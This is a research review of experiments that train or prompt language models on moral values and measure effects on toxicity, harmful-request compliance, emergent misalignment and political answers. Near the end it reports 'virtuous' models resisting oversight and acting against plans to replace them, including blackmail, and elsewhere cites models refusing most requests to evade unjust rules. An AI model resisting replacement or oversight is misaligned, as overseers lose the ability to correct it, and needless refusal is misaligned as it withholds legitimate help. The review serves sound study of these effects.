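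The team measured the probability of each verdict and compared it with that of a copy trained on the same survey with unchanged ratings. This rules out the survey format as the cause of any difference. Their measure is

gain = (change in p for the expected verdict) − (change in p for the opposite verdict) + ½ (change in p for the remaining verdict).

Suppose weakening security raises the probability of blaming the poster from 30 to 38 per cent, lowers that of excusing them from 60 to 50, and raises that of a neutral verdict from 10 to 12. The gain is then 8 + 10 + 1 = 19 per cent, with the neutral change counted at half. Across the seven values with enough posts, the average gain was 18.5 per cent for Qwen, 10.6 for Llama and 5.1 for Falcon. Probability that moves from one verdict to its opposite counts twice, so Qwen's result is equivalent to moving about 9 percentage points from one verdict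 to the other, and Falcon's to moving fewer than 3.

The drop in a value's rating poorly predicted how much the judgments changed. Qwen's self-direction and security ratings both fell by about 3 points, but the gain in judgments was 8.7 per cent for self-direction and 60.7 per cent for security. Qwen's conformity rating fell by 3.1 points, but its conformity judgments moved slightly in the wrong direction, as they did in the other two models.

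Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording of the statements affected the results. Most conformity statements were about following rules or holding back, while statements for other values more often described doing something. When the team rewrote the conformity statements in more active language, the gain became positive in all three models, though it stayed below 4 per cent. When they made the universalism statements sound more passive, Qwen's gain went from 14.6 to −11.8 per cent. This reversal suggests that the model had learned something less stable than a new priority.

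The method and direction of the change also mattered. DPO on the same survey material produced results ranging from a 3.6 per cent loss to a 1.1 per cent gain. Altering the models' internal activations, without any training, produced results ranging from a 0.8 per cent loss to a 1.2 per cent gain. Training the models to rate a value at 6 instead of 1 moved judgments much less, by 2.1 per cent in the intended direction in Qwen, because most ratings were already high and had little room to rise. This limits developers in practice, since they usually want to strengthen a value that a model already endorses.

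The Reddit results do not show whether behaviour changed as selectively as the survey ratings did. The team tested each model only on posts about its own target value, so the model whose security value had been weakened judged only conflicts about security. If that model had become harsher towards everyone who posts, it could get a high gain without any change specific to security. Testing it on the posts about benevolence or achievement would show whether this had happened.

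A test with text-based adventure games measured unethical acts, which the survey did not cover. The games reward players for reaching goals and scoring points. After training to care less about achievement, all three models scored fewer points and committed fewer unethical acts, although the drop in unethical acts was small for Llama. This makes sense because a player who cares less about points has less reason to cheat for them. Training the models to care less about power reduced unethical acts in Qwen and Falcon but increased them in Llama.

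## Does moral training make models more willing to support harm?

A language model can support harm in at least three ways. It can judge a harmful act permissible, for example by saying that the surgeon in the Transplant dilemma may kill one patient to save five. It can help with a harmful request, such as by telling a user how to drug someone's drink. It can also produce toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenities, even when nobody asked for it. Researchers test the first with dilemmas and questionnaires, the second with collections of harmful requests such as HarmBench, and the third with software that rates how rude or hostile a passage is.

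### Why a verdict is not an offer of help

A utilitarian verdict on Transplant depends on the case stipulating that the killing will save five people and have no other consequences. A user who wants to drug a drink offers no such guarantees, and a consistent utilitarian would expect answering the request to do more harm than good. Training on sacrifice cases could therefore make a model more accepting of instrumental harm without changing what it refuses, and there is no obvious reason to expect such training to produce more insults. The high utilitarian score in MoralReason is thus evidence only about verdicts.

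Models can also approve of an act and still decline to help with it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 configurations of recent models for help evading rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. One request came from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests, although in most cases they engaged with the reason the rule did not deserve obedience.

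A model's reluctance to write about harm can also distort its moral verdicts. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning, gave models the same utilitarian instruction, to sacrifice one person to save five, in cases ranging from pulling a switch to Transplant. The models followed it less often as the required act became more direct. A model that judges the killing in Transplant wrong may be avoiding violent text rather than applying a deontological rule.

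Toxicity is also different from willingness to support harm. Polite instructions for making nerve gas would get a low toxicity score, and a film review full of swear words would get a high one. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) makes the same distinction, using toxicity scores for answers that had already complied with a harmful request.

### Training on 154 sets of values

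Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, trained 154 versions of Meta's Llama-2 7B, each to hold a different profile of Schwartz values. Fourteen profiles were extreme. Ten gave one value the top rating of 6 and all the others a 1, and four did the same for a group of related values. The other 140 came from real people in the European Social Survey, with ten resembling each extreme profile.

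In training, a model first learned to argue about social issues in line with its profile, using about 8,000 arguments labelled with values. It then learned to predict how much someone with that profile would agree with statements about values. On a separate 40-item questionnaire, the trained models matched their target profiles more closely than a model that was only given the profile in its prompt.

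To measure toxicity, the team gave each model 3,000 provocative sentence openings and sampled ten completions of each. An opening counted as toxic if at least one of the ten completions scored 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. A second test used 17,700 openings about people from disfavoured social groups, such as "The dumb grandpa had a job as", and measured how often the completion was negative about the group.

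| Training | Openings with a toxic completion (%) | Negative completions about a group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.02 | 7.59 |
| Instructions (Alpaca) | 4.89 | 15.85 |
| Instructions (Dolly) | 5.92 | 15.48 |
| Grammar correction | 5.16 | 11.66 |
| Dialogue summaries | 17.61 | 22.44 |
| None, values described in the prompt | 17.71 | 16.31 |
| Values, average of 154 models | 30.93 | 18.49 |

One toxic completion in ten is enough to count towards the toxicity rate, so the figures make the models sound more toxic than they are. A model could score 31 per cent even if fewer than 4 per cent of its completions were toxic, and 17 per cent with fewer than 2 per cent. Still, the rate nearly doubled after training on values, and none of the other training sets had this effect. Training on values also raised negativity about social groups, but training on dialogue summaries raised it more.

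The models did not copy their toxicity from the training data. Choi and colleagues used the same software to score more than 8,000 training arguments for toxicity, and only five scored above 0.5, with none above 0.7.

It is less clear whether the values themselves caused the rise in toxicity. The 154 profiles include opposites, such as caring only about power and caring only about universalism, so a rise in the average points to something the profiles share. Describing the values in the prompt hardly changed toxicity, although it conveyed the values less accurately than training did. The trained models had all learned from arguments about controversial topics. In one sample, a model trained on a profile high in self-direction completed a sentence about a band by swearing at its lyrics and complaining about the state of "this thread", as if writing on an internet forum. Training on arguments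 may have made the model more likely to imitate writing from places like forums, where people argue. Training a copy on the same arguments, with the values mixed at random so that they form no consistent profile, would show how much of the rise came from the debate format.

### Power, hate speech and deception

Choi and colleagues then tested help with harmful requests, using 330 requests in 11 categories from one collection and 700 in 14 overlapping categories from another. GPT-4o judged the answers. The team fitted regressions across the 154 models to find which values went with more harmful answers in each category. These are the links they discuss:

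| Value | More harmful answers | Fewer harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Abuse, deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violations |
| Achievement | | Hate speech, sexual content |
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
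| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | |
| Security | | Financial advice |

The researchers explain most of these links with psychology. People who want power may insult others to assert dominance, and people who value pleasure may seek out sexual content. Universalism is correlated with political activism in surveys, which could explain why the universalist models would write aggressive campaign material. One universalist model generated a response defending violence as sometimes necessary in an unjust world.

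Some of the explanations Choi and colleagues give don't fit their results well. To explain why achievement was associated with less sexual content, they cite a study in which students with lower academic achievement showed earlier interest in sex, but students can do badly at school and still care about success. They also cite research linking power to interpersonal violence in people, but their models trained to value power gave fewer harmful answers about physical violence. They attribute this result to the training data, in which arguments labelled with power often called for preventing violence. They trace the link between stimulation and obeying the law to the training data too, since one debate about stimulation concerned police entrapment and both sides were tough on criminals. To explain the link between universalism and deception, they suggest that the model may have treated lying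 as serving the common good, but they say this link needs more research.

The explanations based on the training data seem more convincing and may apply more widely. If some of the arguments labeled with a value happen to be about crime, a model trained on that value also learns opinions about crime. The odd pairings would then reflect which debates the collection contains. Researchers could check this by training on a second set of arguments that pairs the same values with different topics.

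Another possibility is that the models learned a habit of wording from their training. Five of the eight sample answers that illustrate the links begin with "Because". Asked why French people smell of cheese and onions, a model trained on stimulation replied that they come from the same region as Roquefort. A model that has practised supplying reasons will tend to supply one for any claim in a question, including a bigoted one. This would raise discrimination scores most on questions that begin with "why", whatever the model's values. It wouldn't explain why results differed between values, unless the training arguments for some values used that wording more than others did.

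Some of the links may also be due to chance. Ten values and 25 categories make 250 possible links, and even if no real links existed, a conventional 5 per cent test would flag about a dozen of them. One of the collections has only 30 requests per category, so a few unusual answers can shift a model's rate noticeably.

### Telling a model to disregard a value

If universalism really causes a model to help with deception, telling the model to set universalism aside should reduce the harm. Choi and colleagues tried this on the three categories with the strongest positive links. For each category they used the 11 models trained on the linked value and on the profiles of people most like it. The prompt acknowledged that the model might hold the value and asked it to disregard the value in this context. These are the percentages of answers with the worst possible harm score:

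| Category (linked value) | Untrained | Value-trained | Value-trained, told to disregard the value | Value-trained, told to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content (self-direction) | 65 | 56 | 13 | 26 |
| Deception (universalism) | 40 | 41 | 25 | 25 |
| Political campaigning (universalism) | 51 | 32 | 15 | 17 |

The instruction worked on the value-trained models even though it didn't mention safety. It had a much smaller effect on the untrained model, where the rates fell to 54, 36 and 35 per cent. We would expect this if training had given the models a value that the prompt could switch off. But the value-trained models also responded more strongly to the safety prompt, so they may simply have become more sensitive to instructions. The team didn't ask the models to disregard an unrelated value, such as tradition in the case of deception. If that had worked equally well, the wording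 of the request would be the more likely cause.

The instruction was also less reliable on newer models without value training. It lowered Llama-3.1 8B's average harm score on deception from 3.86 to 3.59 out of 5, but the share of answers with the worst score rose from 46 to 47 per cent. On adult content, it barely changed Gemma-2 9B's average score, while the safety prompt cut that score from 4.22 to 2.94.

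The first two columns of the table are more relevant to spillover. The value-trained models were about as harmful as the untrained one on deception and less harmful on the other two, even though the team had picked the values with the strongest links to harm. The regressions compare value-trained models with one another, so a positive link for universalism means only that universalist models were more harmful than, for example, models trained on security. The paper's conclusion that value training makes models more prone to harm therefore rests on toxic and negative completions, because its figures for harmful requests weakly suggest the opposite.

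### Training on global citizenship

Values can also make models safer. *When Personas Become Harmful* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user gives a model a character with strong values and asks it about a controversial topic. In one example, the character commands a paramilitary heritage group and regards dissent as sedition. When asked whether soldiers should police the streets of Washington, the model in that role called for overwhelming force and described anything less as cowardice. The combination of character and topic produced this harmful response without a malicious request.

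Shen and colleagues collected about 11,000 topics from debate websites and news reports. GPT-4.1 wrote characters based on Schwartz values and revised them repeatedly to get a harmful answer from GPT-4o-mini. This worked for 47 per cent of the debate topics and 55 per cent of the news topics. A model then rewrote the harmful answers to follow UNESCO's principles of global citizenship, which include human rights and respect for diversity, while keeping as much of the character's view as possible. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers. A judge scored harm and faithfulness to the character from 0 to 1.

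| Model | Harm, no character | Harm, with character | Harm, with character, after training | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.113 | 0.619 | 0.369 | 0.809 | 0.728 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.078 | 0.647 | 0.394 | 0.816 | 0.769 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.051 | 0.574 | 0.251 | 0.789 | 0.671 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.035 | 0.420 | 0.268 | 0.639 | 0.649 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.026 | 0.616 | 0.245 | 0.842 | 0.635 |

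Harm fell in every model after the training, though it stayed well above its level when the models played no character. Part of the fall came from the models playing the character less faithfully, most clearly in Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-8B is the best evidence that the training also reduced harm in other ways, because its harm score fell by more than a third while its faithfulness rose slightly. When the team added DPO, harm fell further in four of the models, but so did faithfulness.

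Most of this is not spillover, since the test used the same kind of character and topic as the training. The same principles defined harm for both the rewriting and the judge, so the models were partly learning to meet the judge's criteria. Human annotators agreed with 93 per cent of the judge's harmful labels but found harm in 24 per cent of the in-character answers it had labelled safe, so the scores after training may understate harm.

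A toxicity test without characters comes closer to measuring spillover. Shen and colleagues ran one using sentence openings from the same source as Choi and colleagues, and the average toxicity score fell by 23 per cent in Gemma3-4B and 20 per cent in Gemma3-12B. Both models had started at only about 0.005 out of 1, so the absolute change was tiny. The team didn't train a comparison model on polite rewrites without the principles, so politeness alone might explain the drop.

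### From bad trivia to moral opinions

If training a model on values can change how harmful it is, training it to be harmful might also change its values. Researchers can test this using emergent misalignment, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* after fine-tuning models on insecure code.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff produced the same effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They fine-tuned one set of models on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to repair the models by training them on correct answers to the same questions. At each stage they gave the models 320 provocative prompts, sampled ten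 answers to each and kept only the most harmful. They also gave the models a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

The team put the questionnaire results on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. Negative scores mean that a model leans the way the original model mainly described itself as leaning, for example towards care over harm. Positive scores mean that it leans the opposite way, and 0 means no preference. Averaged over the three sizes, the scores were:

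| Stage | Harm, trivia | Foundations, trivia | Harm, code | Foundations, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | −0.17 | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| Misaligned | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.29 |
| Repaired | 0.43 | −0.30 | 0.24 | −0.12 |

Fine-tuning on wrong trivia answers shifted the models' moral answers in the harmful direction, especially on care. Vaugrante and colleagues call this an inversion, but the average score of 0.09 is closer to no preference than to the opposite preference, and a model that answered the questionnaire at random would score about 0. Random answering can't explain everything, because the same models chose the harmful option 92 per cent of the time when asked what they would prefer to do in hypothetical situations.

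A habit of giving wrong answers might explain both results. A model that has learned from trivia to pick the wrong option could treat "avoid harm where possible" as the right answer and choose the other one. That would be spillover from the training, but it need not involve any moral outlook. Adding questions with no moral content would help to distinguish this habit from a moral outlook. If the model also rejects obvious truths about geography, its rejection of care is weaker evidence of a moral outlook.

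Good results on the moral questionnaire were a poor sign that the code models and the repaired trivia models were safe. The code models became considerably more harmful, yet their questionnaire answers moved further towards the original models' moral leanings. The repaired trivia models had a better foundations score than the original models, but their harm score was still about six times as high. The researchers attribute some of the inconsistency to ambiguous questionnaire items.

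### Why the results point both ways

The effect of moral training depends largely on how often the model already refuses harmful requests. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026), constitution-based refusal training lowered harm under all four constitutions, but it started from a helpful-only model, which refused almost nothing. A commercial chat model that already refuses almost everything harmful has little room to improve, so any change in its refusals is likely to make it more harmful.

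Training on the same data can reduce harmful output in one experiment and increase it in another. Alpaca is a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, training on it cut toxic completions from 17 to 5 per cent. The model's sample outputs from before this training continue the user's text instead of answering it, as a model without chat training would, and learning to answer instructions probably made it more polite. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used Alpaca to train seven chat models that already refused most harmful requests. The models became more willing to comply in all 21 training runs, with a median rise of 22 percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B declined to explain how to rob a bank before the training, but after 1,600 Alpaca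 examples it gave an answer that began with planning the robbery.

Across all their datasets and training methods, Cao and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 points in 84 of 138 models. Training on general instructions usually had this effect, while training on maths problems or medical exam questions mostly did not. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed compliance by up to 26 points. If compliance rises by 10 or 20 points after moral fine-tuning, the moral content may therefore not be the cause.

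The team also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in the original chat model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe still separated the two almost perfectly in every model, including one that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests. Its readings changed only at the point just before the answer began, where harmful requests scored closer to harmless ones. This suggests that fine-tuning can weaken refusals without erasing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests from the model's activations. It doesn't prove that the model uses this distinction, since a probe shows only what information the activations contain.

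The form of the training data also matters. Value arguments always take a side and contain no refusals, whereas half of the constitution-based training data consists of refusals. Global citizenship training falls in between because its rewritten answers still express a view, but more mildly. These experiments differ in both values and format, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Arora and colleagues' results hint that format is important, since steering models towards creativity lowered refusals more than steering them towards violence did.

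Susceptibility to harmful training varies just as much. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports tests of eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. The researchers measured each of eight harmful behaviours as

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so that 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. If a model was deceptive in 20 per cent of its answers before training and 60 per cent after, Δ is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. The Qwen result may reflect its unusual architecture, because LoRA left much of the network untouched. Gemma-4-31B looked nearly immune, with an average of 0.079, but its score for deception was 0.425. Two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can therefore have quite different faults.

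Even fine-tuning on a harmless preference can produce some apparent misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a model on aesthetic preferences and found that 54 of its 918 coherent answers, or 5.88 per cent, met the usual definition of emergent misalignment. They propose this rate as a baseline for judging other results, so a moral fine-tune with a rate of 6 per cent would not stand out.

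Finally, training can reduce one kind of harm while increasing another. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, compared training on the virtuous and subordinate constitutions with training on a generic list of helpful and harmless principles. The virtuous models refused harmful requests about as well as the generic ones, but agreed more often with statements about gaining power, improving themselves and resisting oversight. The subordinate models agreed with such statements least but helped with harmful requests most. Further training a generic model on virtuous examples increased its agreement with these statements, while further training on generic examples had no significant effect. The content of the constitution is therefore a more likely cause of the increase than fine-tuning in general.

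Larger models showed the same contrast in their behavior. The researchers placed them in simulated jobs and let them learn of a plan to replace them or restrict their access. Virtuous models acted against the plan more often than subordinate ones. However, the scoring counted not only blackmail as acting against the plan but also asking for it to be reconsidered, which many people would expect of a conscientious employee.

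## Does moral training change political answers?

A search found no experiments that fine-tune a model on a moral framework or moral foundation and then measure its politics. In November 2025, Kirgis was still calling for researchers to fine-tune open models to study their moral foundations. The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from studies that trained models on whole profiles of values, told them in a prompt what to value, or altered their internal activations, and then asked them political questions.

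### Predicting opinions from values

Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) came closest to a direct test in *From Values to Opinions*. They fine-tuned 128 copies of LLaMA-7B, each to match a different profile of ratings for the ten Schwartz values. A hundred profiles described clusters of similar people among 54,763 respondents to the European Social Survey, and the other 28 were national averages. The training data were arguments labelled with values, like those Choi and colleagues used. Each copy learned to begin an argument with "I would say" if every value in the argument had a high enough rating in its profile, and with "I would not say" otherwise. It also learned to state how far it shared each value.

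The team then gave each copy survey questions about politics, religion and other issues, and compared its answers with those of people with the same profile. With answers rescaled from 0 to 1, the average squared error was 0.099, compared with 0.137 to 0.221 for models given the profile only in a prompt.

An error of 0.099 is still large. Its square root is about 0.31, so a typical answer was off by nearly a third of the scale. If the true answers were spread evenly along the scale, a model that always picked the midpoint would have a lower error, 0.083. Training conveyed the profiles better than prompting did, but this doesn't show that a model can work out someone's politics from their values. The result is also weak evidence of spillover, because the training arguments already took sides on contested issues, and an average over 128 profiles doesn't show which value changed which opinion.

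### Twelve models and a political questionnaire

People's moral foundations correlate with their political views. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's political answers change when a prompt assigns it a moral view. This method, moral conditioning, involves no fine-tuning. They tested nine small open models and three OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2.

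The prompt contained six moral questions with the answers already filled in. In the version endorsing care, for example, the model was shown as agreeing that compassion for those who suffer is the most important virtue, and in the rejecting version it was shown as disagreeing. The model then had to give its opinion on each of the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, based on the moral orientation those answers implied. The questions about the five foundations came from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and those about utilitarianism and deontology came from a collection of dilemmas based on historical events.

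Each axis of the test runs from −10 to +10, and positive numbers mean the economic right or social authoritarianism. These are the average scores when endorsing a view minus the average scores when rejecting it:

| Moral view | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | +2.35 | +1.95 |
| Deontology | −1.49 | −0.68 |
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 |
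| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 |

Utilitarianism had the most uniform effect on economic answers. Eleven of the twelve models gave more right-wing answers when endorsing it than when rejecting it, and the other did not move. Only one model crossed from the left half of the economic axis to the right half, so endorsing utilitarianism mostly made models less left-wing without making them right-wing. Care and fairness had much larger average effects, but the direction varied more across models.

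Yuan and colleagues repeated the test with Schwartz values. Power produced the largest rightward shift of anything they tried, +6.22 on the economic axis and +5.38 on the social axis. Universalism moved models the other way, with shifts of −4.20 and −3.76 on the same axes.

### Endorsing a view and rejecting it

None of these figures measures a change from the untouched model. Each one adds two changes together:

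endorsing − rejecting = (endorsing − untouched) + (untouched − rejecting).

The reported shift combines the effects of both instructions, so it is twice the effect of either only if they push a model equally far in opposite directions. For care, the effects are probably very unequal. Models that endorsed care averaged −4.80 on the economic axis and −4.00 on the social axis, while models that rejected it averaged +0.96 and −0.34. Most untouched models already give left-wing, libertarian answers. If a typical one scored −4 on the economic axis, endorsing care would move it less than a point to the left, and rejecting care would move it about five points to the right.

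Authority shows the opposite pattern. Models that rejected it averaged −4.06 and −4.50, close to the scores of models that endorsed care or deontology, which suggests that these scores are near the models' default. Models that endorsed authority averaged −1.16 and +2.31, so most of the social shift of 6.80 probably comes from endorsement.

A developer is much more likely to train a model to care more about suffering than to reject compassion. Based on these figures, fine-tuning for care could leave a model's politics almost unchanged, while fine-tuning for authority could make its social views much more authoritarian.

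The questionnaires also overlap, which inflates some of the shifts. In the authority condition, the prompt told the model that it agreed that children need to learn respect for authority and that men and women have different roles in society. The Political Compass Test then asked whether discipline is the most important thing for children to learn and whether a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. One of the fairness items is about rich children inheriting money. A model can carry its answer from one question to a near copy of it without connecting morality to politics more deeply. But overlap can't explain all of the shifts. When the prompt told the model that it strongly endorsed or rejected authority, with no questionnaire, the shifts were +2.91 and +9.12.

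### The theory or the dilemmas?

Yuan and colleagues suggest that utilitarianism moves models to the right and towards authoritarianism because people associate maximising total welfare with efficient markets and centralised regulation. But their definition of the economic left includes support for government regulation, so the association with regulation should move models to the left. Utilitarian reasoning also usually favours higher taxes on the rich.

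The team presented utilitarianism in three ways, and the results differ enough to suggest another cause:

| How the prompt presented utilitarianism | Economic axis | Social axis | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six historical dilemmas | +2.35 | +1.95 | 0.75 |
| Six statements from the Oxford scale | +1.05 | +4.01 | 0.79 |
| The name of the theory only | +1.29 | +1.03 | 0.22 |

The last column runs from 0, where the models' movements cancel out, to 1, where all the models move in the same direction.

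In the historical dilemmas, a model that endorses utilitarianism has approved of throwing ten people out of an overcrowded lifeboat, infecting an eight-year-old boy with smallpox to test a vaccine, and torturing a kidnapping suspect to find his victim. It has also approved of killing a few endangered lions and selling their furs to buy land for the rest. These are cases of instrumental harm or rule-breaking for a greater benefit, and none of the six dilemmas is about impartial beneficence. A model that has approved of police torture might well take a harder line on punishment and civil liberties, whatever its view of total welfare.

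The Oxford statements are more balanced. The team used the first six of the nine, three about impartial beneficence and three about instrumental harm. The economic shift fell by more than half and the models agreed less about its direction, perhaps because statements about giving up a kidney or caring equally about everyone on the planet shift answers to the left. The social shift doubled, perhaps because the six include the statement about temporary political oppression.

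When the prompt only named utilitarianism, the models hardly agreed on a direction. Only two more models moved right on the economic axis than moved left. The consistent rightward shift therefore seems to come mainly from the chosen examples, not the general idea of utilitarianism. Separate prompts for impartial beneficence and instrumental harm would test this directly. If the examples are responsible, the beneficence statements should move models left.

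The deontological dilemmas have the same problem with the opposite slant. In them, the model agrees to keep rescuing refugees in the Mediterranean, to protect a Tutsi employee from a mob, and to release eight suspects because one of them is innocent. Agreeing to all this could easily make its answers more left-wing and libertarian, even if it hasn't adopted any theory of duty. When the prompt only named deontology, the economic shift was still to the left, at −2.15, but the social shift changed direction, from −0.68 to +0.89.

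The models' stated reasons also suggest that the dilemmas conveyed little deontology. GPT-4o rated, from 1 to 5, how well a sample of these reasons reflected the assigned view. The average was 4.36 for care, 3.35 for utilitarianism and 2.12 for deontology. Yuan and colleagues think deontology is hard to convey in a few items because it consists of many different duties.

A survey of 100 British and American participants found political differences in the same directions as in the models. It compared groups of 30, split by their answers to the dilemmas. Those who mostly accepted the utilitarian choices scored 0.77 points further right and 1.86 points more authoritarian than those who mostly rejected them. Those who accepted the deontological choices scored 1.34 points further left and 1.52 points more libertarian. With groups this small, the difference of 0.77 could easily be due to chance.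 The survey also can't show whether utilitarianism itself is linked to these political views, because the participants judged the same kinds of case as the models. People who approve of torturing a suspect may be more authoritarian for reasons unrelated to utilitarianism.

### Answering for someone else

The prompts so far asked for the model's own opinion. Yuan and colleagues also asked models to predict the answers of a person with a given moral outlook, and to act as a political strategist choosing the position that would most appeal to such a voter. In each cell, the economic shift comes before the social one:

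| Moral view | Own opinion | Another person | Strategist | Own opinion, view only named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | +2.35, +1.95 | +2.81, +2.82 | +3.50, +4.60 | +1.29, +1.03 |
| Deontology | −1.49, −0.68 | −1.08, −1.46 | −1.47, −1.65 | −2.15, +0.89 |
| Care | −5.76, −3.67 | −5.86, −4.94 | −7.39, −5.31 | −7.26, −5.47 |
| Authority | +2.90, +6.80 | +2.84, +7.53 | +3.64, +9.28 | +2.91, +9.12 |

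Utilitarian training moved a model an average of 3.67 points across the two axes when it gave its own opinion, 5.37 when it predicted another person's, and 6.08 when it played the strategist. As the strategist, models also chose "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" more often. Yuan and colleagues suggest that speaking for someone else loosens constraints on the model's answers.

The simplest reading is that these prompts test what a model has learned about utilitarians or authoritarians. A strategist has a reason to exaggerate, and a model can have learned the stereotype of an authoritarian voter without sharing the voter's views. The first-person prompt also partly tests this knowledge, because it instructs the model to base its political opinions on the moral answers it has just read. A copy of the model fine-tuned on lifeboat cases would not get that instruction.

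Differences between models fit this reading. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model (7 billion parameters) changed its answers least, and the 32-billion model changed them most, ahead of the 72-billion model. The smallest model even moved to the economic left for utilitarianism when it spoke for someone else. A large shift may therefore show that a model is good at playing a part, and it does not measure how tightly the model's own moral and political answers are connected.

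### Pushing activations from authority to care

Changing a model's activations avoids this problem because the prompt contains no moral view to follow. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this in 14 models, made up of seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, such as a teenager laughing at a stranger who drops their groceries, and recorded each model's activations at the end of every scenario. Subtracting the average for authority from the average for care gives a direction v. While the model answered a question, they changed its activations h at one layer to

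h′ = h + αv,

where v has length 1 and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards care and a negative one towards authority. The strongest push in either direction was a fifth of the usual size of the activations at that layer. For each model, the team chose a layer where the push changed answers about care and authority on a moral questionnaire.

They then asked the model to rate its political views from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative) and gave it a standard 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz values. If the model's moral and political answers are linked as they are in people, a push towards care should make it rate itself as more liberal.

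| Outcome | Expected change towards care | Models that changed as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Rise | 11 of 14 |
| Benevolence | Rise | 11 of 14 |
| Tradition | Fall | 11 of 14 |
| Conformity | Fall | 10 of 14 |
| Political self-rating | More liberal | 4 of 14 |

Of the ten models that did not become more liberal, four stayed flat and six became slightly more conservative. Fewer than six became more liberal. This table, from the paper's appendix, does not support the main text's claim that these interventions reliably shift political ideology.

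The successful shifts were also small. The largest was in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, whose rating fell by 0.683 per unit of strength. Strengths ranged from −0.2 to +0.2, so going from the strongest push towards authority to the strongest push towards care changed the rating by about 0.27 points on a seven-point scale.

Yu and colleagues attribute the flat and reversed results to the noise of a single question and to safety training that discourages models from stating a political position. Safety training could explain the four flat results, which all came from instruction-tuned models, but not four of the six reversals, which came from base models without that training. Three of the four successes were base versions of Qwen2.5, so the link between moral training and political answers may depend on what a model family learned from its pretraining text.

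The Schwartz results matched expectations better. Counting two combined scores as well, 76 per cent of the 84 results had the expected sign. The combined scores partly repeat the separate ones, but leaving them out makes almost no difference. Training a model towards care therefore usually changed related values, as the association route predicts, without reliably changing how the model described its politics.

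In the prompting experiment, by contrast, endorsing authority moved nearly every model towards authoritarianism. But the two tests differ, because a model could give harsher answers about crime or schooling without calling itself conservative. Giving the altered models the 62 political propositions would show whether their answers had changed while their self-descriptions had not. Even if altering activations has a weak effect, training could have a stronger one, since Nie and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed moral judgments that altering activations barely affected.

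### Political scores that move after maths training

Even a direct experiment would be hard to interpret, because political test scores change after training that has nothing to do with politics. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets. The datasets came in pairs, one neutral and one political, with a similar task in each pair:

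| Task | Neutral data | Political data |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | News articles labelled by political leaning |
| Conversation | General conversations | Conversations with American voters |
| Answering questions | Maths problems | Political questions and answers |
| Summarising | Scientific papers | Political news |

The team gave the Political Compass Test to the original models and every fine-tuned version, using ten wordings of the instruction and eight combinations of text-generation settings. Four models, four tasks and the test's two axes gave 32 comparisons for each kind of data. Fine-tuning on neutral data significantly changed the score in 26 comparisons, and fine-tuning on political data did so in 24.

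The changes were often as large as those Yuan and colleagues got by prompting. Training Llama3-8B on maths problems moved its economic score by 3.20 points, while training it on political questions and answers moved it by only 0.40. Training Mistral-7B to summarise scientific papers moved its economic score by 4.28 points. For comparison, the gap between endorsing and rejecting utilitarianism was 2.35 points.

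Kamal and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that scores change regardless of what the training data are about. Political data did not cause significant shifts more often than other data, but they often left a model with different scores. Gemma's social score moved by 2.00 points after training on political news articles and by 0.35 after film reviews. A political dataset that contains both left-wing and right-wing text may also have no consistent direction, so counting how often scores change is a poor way to tell whether content matters.

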